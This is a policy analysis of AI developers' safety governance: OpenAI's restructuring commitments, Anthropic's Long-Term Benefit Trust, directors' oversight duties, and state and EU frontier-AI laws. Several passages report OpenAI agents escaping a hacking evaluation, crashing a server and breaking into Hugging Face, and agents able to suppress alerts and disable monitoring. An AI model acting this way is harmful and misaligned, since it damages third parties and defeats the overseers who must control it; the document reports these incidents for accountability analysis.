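A second term in the charter of the business requires its directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security matters. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests on these matters, a stricter rule than their ordinary duty to balance those interests with others.

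OpenAI also agreed to separate the two boards slightly. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, may sit only on the nonprofit's board, but he can observe all of the business's board meetings. Within a year, at least one other director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board.

The attorneys general also gained rights to information. Under the California memorandum, senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of one of the nonprofit's board committees must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, or a reduction in the special shares through which it appoints the directors of the business. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a deal at the nonprofit's expense.

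### Who can enforce them?

Unlike the Accord, the California memorandum is an exchange in which OpenAI made its commitments and the attorney general agreed in return not to object to the restructuring. Both sides accepted that a court in San Francisco would settle their disputes, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent. OpenAI cannot revise it alone, the way a developer can revise its safety framework.

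The attorneys general also have general powers over charities. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are all of humanity. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, explains in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that an attorney general could in principle intervene if the nonprofit's directors failed to remove people who were undermining the mission, or if the committee released a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

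The memorandum gives rights only to its parties, so a hospital, a competitor or a worried employee can complain to the attorney general but cannot enforce the terms. The arrangement therefore depends on how actively two elected officials and their successors enforce it.

It also sets no fine, so a judge would have to decide on a remedy. A judge could easily order OpenAI to appoint a director or hand over a contract. The rule that directors consider only the mission is much harder to enforce because it concerns their reasons, and directors who let a release go ahead can always say they thought the model was safe. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to require that the committee's reasoning be recorded in writing at the time of each important decision, which would make the rule easier to enforce.

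Another weakness is that OpenAI has not published the September 2024 board document that sets out the committee's authority. Under the memorandum, the nonprofit has to notify the attorney general of material changes to that authority but doesn't need permission for them, which is also a weakness. It agreed that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, so it could not abolish that power this way, but it might narrow the committee's role in other respects.

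Investors also have some influence over the directors. Shareholders can remove directors of the business by a two-thirds vote, although other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Nearly the same people sit on both boards, so to enforce its contract against the business, the nonprofit would need its directors to sue a company they also run.

### The first year

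In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the commitments one by one. It judged OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt releases because Kolter had testified in Musk's lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*, that the committee twice formally requested a delay and caused other delays by asking for more data. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony partly answers Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. But the company accepted these requests, and as far as the public knows, the committee has not had to overrule managers who refused.

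The coalition called OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on three other points: whether directors consider only the mission on safety matters, whether the nonprofit gets the staff and resources it needs, and whether most directors of the business are really independent.

Not For Private Gain relies mainly on the Hugging Face attack for its first claim. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to a hacking evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed its evaluations three days later. The attack followed within days. This looks like poor judgment, but it doesn't show that any director put profit ahead of the mission, and Not For Private Gain acknowledges that outsiders don't know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. Whether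 the committee was told seems more important than the motive. Its remit covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could have demanded a better-sealed test environment, but only if it knew there was a problem.

The complaint about staff is better supported. The nonprofit had hired people to give away money, but there was no public sign of anyone employed full time to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the business is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That is an odd description of a body that can stop a release, though it may be less revealing than it sounds because he was answering a question about research staff.

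OpenAI has described the committee differently. It said the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack. In a 9 September statement, the OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit's current name) said the committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, and credited the two attorneys general with helping to strengthen the company's governance.

The same statement announced that Paul Christiano would join the nonprofit's board and the committee. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021, later founded the Alignment Research Center, and advises the federal government on testing models. He counts as the second separate director because he is only a non-voting observer on the board of the business, so OpenAI met that requirement seven weeks before the one-year deadline.

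*OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' scorecard published around the anniversary, called this the bare minimum, because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. The nine include David Vélez and Robin Vince, bankers whom OpenAI added in July, according to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement.

The choice of Christiano for OpenAI's board went beyond the minimum. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He is unlikely to approve decisions without scrutiny, but he has only one vote on the board.

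OpenAI kept a promise that had a date, a clear test and an official who could sue, but it was also one of the easiest promises in the agreement to keep. The terms on information and resources matter more, and they may soon be properly tested because the California attorney general's office is investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

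Anthropic was never a charity, so it did not need an attorney general to agree to its governance. In 2023, it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and have expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The trust holds a single Class T share, which pays it nothing but lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors.

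The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would first have to install directors willing to do so. Its disclosed voting powers do not include a veto over a particular release, although it can request an outside review under Anthropic's safety framework. It has more power over the company as a whole than OpenAI's committee has over OpenAI, but it would be slower to stop an imminent release.

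Anthropic's seven founders hold most of the remaining control. The company has five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders' company owns one special share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, public shareholders share the other 49.9%, so they can't outvote the founders even if they all agree.

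When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and described this as a failsafe for an experimental design. Mowshowitz concludes from the 2026 filing that the founders and employees can still overrule the trust if they act together. The trust is supposed to check the decisions of those same people, so it is most secure when they disagree.

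A reasonable case for such an override is that five trustees whom nobody could remove or overrule might make terrible decisions about a very powerful technology, and few people have experience with a body like this. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing explains its provisions for changes to the trust's share as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if the share ended up with someone who had no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose. But keeping this flexibility makes Anthropic's commitment less binding.

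Mowshowitz also objects that the trust, which he expects to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, is "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its present chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. A trust that picks directors may most need good general judgment, but it would then depend on other people to tell it whether a model was dangerous.

Anthropic warned investors that the trust and the founders may have different interests from other shareholders, and said its structure has no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. It also warned that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. An investor who later sued because Anthropic had held back a model would have to contend with those warnings.

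### Directors' existing duty to monitor

Most of the Accord's signatories have nothing like OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust. Their directors may still have to set up a way to learn about serious safety risks, because Delaware courts have required this since 1996.

The rule comes from a case about Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after employees allegedly gave doctors illegal payments for referring patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. The judge thought the directors would probably have won, and he approved a modest settlement. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting important problems to them. He also wrote that this kind of claim is possibly the hardest to win in corporate law.

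It is hard to hold directors liable for poor oversight because carelessness is not enough. Shareholders must show either that the directors made no real effort to create a reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored its reports. Because shareholders sue on the company's behalf, they must usually also show that asking the board to bring the case would be pointless. Judges dismiss most of these claims before trial.

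*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, made only ice cream. In 2015, listeria from its plants caused an outbreak that killed three people. Blue Bell recalled all its products, closed its plants, laid off more than a third of its workforce and had to bring in an outside investor on costly terms. A shareholder obtained the board's records and found almost nothing about food safety. His complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule that managers report on it. Managers had received alarming test results for years, but the minutes contained no record of the directors hearing about them.

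Blue Bell answered that it followed food regulations and that managers kept the board informed about operations in general. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only food, so the directors needed their own system for monitoring it, even if managers complied with regulations. The parties later settled.

A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss the subject. Shareholders alleged that the board treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. The threat of liability also led Boeing to agree to add a director with experience in aviation or product safety and to appoint an ombudsperson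 for employees, but only after both crashes.

### What this means for the Accord's board committee

A frontier developer's directors would find it hard to argue that dangerous models are a side issue, especially if their company had signed a document calling the controls and audits critical. If the board had no regular way of hearing about escapes and failed tests, its directors would be in a similar position to Blue Bell's.

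The main counterargument is that these cases mostly concern breaches of law. Delaware judges have been much less willing to blame directors for misjudging a business risk. In 2009, one dismissed the central claims that Citigroup's directors were liable for failing to foresee losses on risky mortgages. Frontier developers are subject to far fewer detailed safety laws than food and aircraft makers. A model breaking into another company's computers may well involve a breach of law, but a model turning out to be more dangerous than expected may not. This argument will weaken as states pass more safety statutes.

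The Accord's committee would help protect directors, because shareholders can hardly claim that a board made no effort when it has a committee that meets and receives reports. But the reports would also show what the directors knew. If an auditor gave a warning, the minutes recorded no response, and an accident followed, shareholders would have good evidence of conscious disregard.

Anthropic could designate its board's existing safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. OpenAI's case is less clear, because the Accord promises a committee of the company's own board, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit.

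The duty gives much less support to the auditor pledge. Directors may choose their reporting system, so a company without an external auditor on 1 January could point to an internal team that reports to the board every month. Shareholders could cite the pledge as evidence that the company thought an outside check necessary, but that would not make the auditor compulsory.

Not every signatory falls under Delaware's rules. SpaceX, for example, moved its legal home to Texas in 2024. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies set a minimum stake, as high as 3% of the shares, that shareholders must own before they can sue on the company's behalf. Wherever shareholders bring such a suit, any money they win goes to the company, so a hospital whose computers the company's model damaged would get none of it.

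## When does a statute turn a developer's own policy into a legal duty?

Legislators can make a developer's safety policy binding without writing the policy themselves. The law requires the developer to publish a safety framework, which sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The developer must then follow the framework and not mislead anyone about whether it does. If it breaks either rule, a public official can ask a court to penalize it.

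When a statute requires a developer to follow its own framework, the developer decides what its legal duty is. Suppose one developer promises in its framework that an outside firm will examine its controls every year, while a competitor promises only to consult outside experts when that seems useful. Only the first developer can violate the statute by having no auditor.

### California's SB 53

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. In the act's opening findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, the legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but it thought that not all of these developers reported consistently enough to protect the public.

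The act covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that also had revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. Five of the Accord's six signatories probably meet both thresholds. Nvidia easily has the revenue, but it mainly sells chips, so the act covers it only if it trains a model that large itself.

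A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The act also lists the kinds of incident that count, such as a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, three of them institutional: internal governance, the use of third parties to assess risks and protections, and the response to critical safety incidents.

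A framework that left out third parties altogether would not comply with the act. But the act only requires a framework to "describe" outside assessment and sets no minimum amount, so one that described occasional reviews at the company's discretion would probably comply.

A developer can also change its framework at any time, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. For example, it could drop an annual audit in March and explain why in April. A law like this would not have stopped Anthropic from giving up its specific limit in February 2026, as long as the company published its reasons, which it did.

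The act does require one institution, whatever the framework contains. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel through which employees who work on critical safety risks can report serious dangers or breaches of the law. The company must tell the employee every month what it is doing about the report. Officers and directors must see the reports at least once a quarter, except those that accuse them personally. Employees also have a remedy that the public lacks, because courts can award legal fees to someone who sues successfully under this part of the act.

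Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face would have to fit that category, and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that escaping from a test environment isn't deception. In October, OpenAI discovered that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which looks closer to the definition.

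Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. Even for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, the maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a competitor or watchdog group that notices a breach can only complain about it.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A watchdog group made the first public allegation within six weeks of the act taking effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, this was the first launch OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity capability, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

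The group, the Midas Project, argued that this label triggered another requirement. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The group saw no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the release, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

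OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. It had included this reading in the safety report it published with the model. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed.

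The narrower reading makes some sense, since a model that can't act alone for long has fewer opportunities to go rogue. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The framework's last revision had listed long-range autonomy only as a research category, meaning that OpenAI was still developing evaluations for it. So on OpenAI's reading, it could leave out a safeguard because a model lacked an ability that it could not yet measure properly. The Midas Project also pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

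The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity.

The attorney general's office told Nolan it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No ruling or penalty over the allegation had become public by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether a court would accept OpenAI's reading.

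A judge would have to decide who benefits from the ambiguity in the framework. In contract cases, courts often read unclear wording against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. Courts must construe the act liberally, but that requirement applies to the act itself, not to OpenAI's framework. The act also exempts statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but only from its ban on misleading statements. A company that sincerely misreads its own framework therefore has a defence against the charge of misleading the public, but apparently none against the charge of breaking the framework.

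### Why a developer might promise less

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said SB 53's requirement is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and not violate it. The easiest way for a company to comply with such a law is to adopt a plan that is hard to violate.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* was flexible before the law existed. It presents its safeguards as the kinds "we expect to need", and Fortune (2025) quoted a clause under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company that invokes such a clause is following its framework, so the attorney general would have no breach to punish.

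A developer can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document from the one it publishes to comply with the law. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach and includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic had already published a compliance framework for California separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

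A company may have an innocent reason to keep its statutory framework separate from its voluntary policy, since a regulator wants a document organised around the statute, while researchers want one they can revise as they learn. But the law may then not enforce the promises that go furthest. The attorney general could answer that SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so a company can't take a policy outside the law by giving it another title. I expect courts would have some sympathy for that argument, but none has ruled on it.

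A developer also gains less by moving a promise to another document, because the ban on misleading statements covers anything it says in any document about how it manages catastrophic risk.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* lists claims under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both of which predate SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

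The older laws may be more useful to Bonta. He is seeking $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*), far below SB 53's maximum. But he also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*), and SB 53's penalty clause provides for neither.

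### Laws about auditors

Illinois requires large AI developers with revenue above $500 million to retain an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, rather than leaving outside audits to each company's framework. Governor JB Pritzker signed the requirement into law on 6 July 2026 as part of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the act as the first American law to mandate third-party audits for large AI developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

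The technology distributor Carahsoft summarizes the terms. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the report. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

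This is much stronger than the Accord, under which the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board. It also avoids disputes like OpenAI's with the Midas Project, at least over whether an auditor exists. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to demonstrate that their processes work.

But a compliance audit is only as demanding as the rules the developer must follow, and the developer writes many of those in its own framework. A developer that promises little could get an excellent report. The developer also hires the auditor, which creates the usual risk of leniency.

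California took a different approach in two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 813 creates what its State Senate sponsor calls a "voluntary flexible framework" for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems, and sets requirements for their expertise. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* summarises a March draft of the bill that would have required auditors to enrol with the state and banned conflicts of interest.

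Neither law appears to require developers to hire an auditor. Both regulate the auditors themselves, which could still help with the Accord, because its signatories promised an "independent" auditor without defining the word. A signatory that chose an auditor from California's registry would have a decent answer to the charge that its auditor wasn't independent.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely resembles SB 53. It requires developers to publish a framework and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The act also creates a state office, within the Department of Financial Services, to oversee developers. It doesn't mandate audits, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues,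 2026) says that Illinois goes a significant step further than New York and California on this point.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act states these duties broadly, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in more detail how a company can meet them.

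The Code's safety chapter has unusually detailed commitments about institutions. A signatory must assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring systemic risk, and for assuring the board that this work is adequate. It must give those responsible staff, money, information and computing power. It must also have qualified independent outsiders evaluate its models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory searched properly and found nobody qualified.

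The deadline for a first report on a serious incident depends on the harm. A company has two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A cyberattack counts even if it injures nobody, which is not the case under most of California's definition.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, but doesn't make breaking the Code a separate offence. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means and can expect more questions. Meta therefore has the same statutory duties as OpenAI but hasn't accepted the Code's account of how to fulfil them.

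Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and restrict a model or have the company withdraw it. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, hundreds of times the most that California can seek for one violation of SB 53.

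The Commission can also make a company's promise binding by formal decision if the company offers, while discussing a systemic risk with the Commission, to take measures against that risk. An auditor pledge made binding this way would be enforceable without any argument about contracts or reliance.

### Will Congress replace the state laws?

Congress could override the state laws, and some members have tried. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and a later attempt through a defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws it considered onerous. The order puts pressure on states but doesn't repeal their laws.

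In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft that offered more in exchange. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. In return, large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The audit duty would have been stricter than Illinois's, but it would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

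The draft later became separate bills, with the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Critics objected that this was hard to distinguish from abolishing them.

The bargaining changed when Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Trahan is now reworking the bill to override only state laws less strict than the federal one, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The state laws therefore stand for now. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to start again, and the new Democratic majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

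### Which duties reach the auditor pledge?

| Law | Does it require an outside check? | Who enforces it? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Only as far as the company's framework promises one | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | No general audit duty | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Yes, every year | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
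| EU AI Act, for signatories of the Code | Usually, for evaluating models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

No American statute will require any of the six companies to have hired the auditor it promised by 1 January 2027. Illinois will require an auditor a year later, for roughly the job in the Accord's September text, assessing whether controls work. The European evaluators test the models themselves, which is closer to the December wording about monitoring model safety, so a company might try to count one contract towards both the European evaluation and the December commitment.

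SB 53 could make the pledged external audit a legal duty sooner if a signatory chose to add it to its California framework. The attorney general could then seek a penalty if the audit never took place. The company could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and give a reason.

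## Have AI developers built the institutions they promised?

Enough time has passed to check whether companies kept the 2023 White House commitments, which were not legally binding. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that eventually signed. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024. A company got a point only if those publications showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

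The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The seven companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. The two extra months hardly explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score isn't evidence that signing changed what a company did.

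Four of the indicators concern institutions:

| Indicator | Companies with the point, out of 16 | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Set up or join a forum for sharing information | 16 | Membership of a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body |
| Have a forum that shares information on risks | 7 | Mostly membership of the Frontier Model Forum |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 | Google and Inflection |
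| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 | Anthropic |

The companies did best where they could join a body that someone else had built. Only two of the 16 earned the point for a trust and safety team, which required a company to identify the team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Google and Inflection qualified by building the team's assessments into their checks before launch and letting it use a full range of tools against malicious users. The other 14 showed less in public, including OpenAI, which had the highest overall score. That is a poor precedent for the Accord, whose signatories again promised to "empower" a team.

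A company can have a good team and still score zero, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting and companies have security reasons not to describe how they watch for disloyal staff. A score can also be too high, because it relies on documents the companies write, and the researchers ignored leaks and press reports. OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research although it had dissolved its best-known safety team seven months before the cut-off. Inflection got the point for its trust and safety team although Microsoft had hired away most of the company's staff in March 2024.

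Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review avoided part of this problem in 2024 by asking the seven original signatories directly what they had done, and six answered. She found more progress on technical measures, such as testing and watermarking, than on sharing information. Wang and colleagues say their results largely agree with hers.

The latest independent scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that has campaigned for a pause in AI development. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute's summary shows that Anthropic got the only B for governance and accountability,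 and four companies failed that category.

The experts' comments are more useful here than the grades. They could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. They wanted OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and they found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. They also told Google DeepMind and Meta to establish audits. The index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so it gives a reasonable picture of what five of the Accord's six signatories had before they signed. (It doesn't cover Nvidia.)

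### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the clearest case of an institution that developers promised and then built. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 as a nonprofit industry association, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It has an executive director, publishes technical reports on how to carry out safety frameworks, and helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. In 2025, its members signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities.

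The Forum's six members had the six highest scores in the study by Wang and colleagues, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other companies. The Forum may have helped, since it wrote some of its reports partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments. But its members are mostly the richest developers with the largest safety staffs, and they would probably have scored well without it.

The Forum has lasted partly because it can't inspect its members or delay their releases, so companies have had little reason to leave or close it. Neither xAI nor Nvidia belonged to it at the end of 2024, though both later signed the Accord. The government now plans to discuss the Accord with companies through the Forum.

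### Three bodies that did not last

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work. In May 2024, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people, that the team never received the promised share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests.

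OpenAI said it was integrating the work into its wider research. That summer, Altman described the 20% as a commitment to safety efforts across the whole company. This broader commitment is much easier to keep, because OpenAI decides which of its projects count as safety work.

The original pledge was unusually specific but had large gaps. It covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of it. OpenAI also gave no yearly schedule, so it could fall far behind and say that the rest was coming. Outsiders could not see how much computing power the team was using.

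Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council lasted just over a week. Google announced it on 26 March 2019 as a group of eight outsiders who would meet four times that year and advise on issues such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member resigned. On 4 April, Google ended the council, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment", and promised to find other ways to get outside opinions.

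Google presumably wanted a range of political views on its ethics council, which was a sensible aim. But Google alone had chosen the members, so every objection to a member was also an objection to Google, and the company could end the dispute by dissolving the council. Even if the council had continued, it would have had no power over Google's projects.

DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of selling their London laboratory to Google in 2014. Google never published the names of the board's members. According to Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024), the board met only once, at SpaceX in 2015, and Elon Musk attended. Musk co-founded OpenAI later that year. DeepMind then negotiated for years over a legal structure that would give it more independence, arguing that no single company should control such powerful technology.

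The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended those talks, and that a council consisting mostly of Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work. DeepMind responded that its partnership with Google had been very successful, but even a successful partnership doesn't address the founders' original worry about who would control the technology.

DeepMind created one outside body that worked for a while, a panel set up in 2016 to review its health business, which handled British patients' records. The panel commissioned its own security tests and published critical annual reports in 2017 and 2018. It ended after Google took over the health business from DeepMind.

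Nobody outside these companies could force them to keep the bodies open, whereas California's attorney general now has that power over OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. These cases don't show how often such bodies fail, however. They are well known because they ended publicly, and a safety team that does its job for years rarely makes the news.

### How quickly did OpenAI respond?

OpenAI's incidents in 2026 are a rough test of how well it can respond to failures. An incident response team has to notice a problem, stop it, tell the people affected and prevent it from happening again.

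OpenAI did not detect the Hugging Face breach in time to stop it. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that AI agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the company found on 20 July, 11 days after the first recorded action and a week after the last, that its own agents were probably responsible. The Iowa Attorney General and her fellow signatories say that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the FBI by then.

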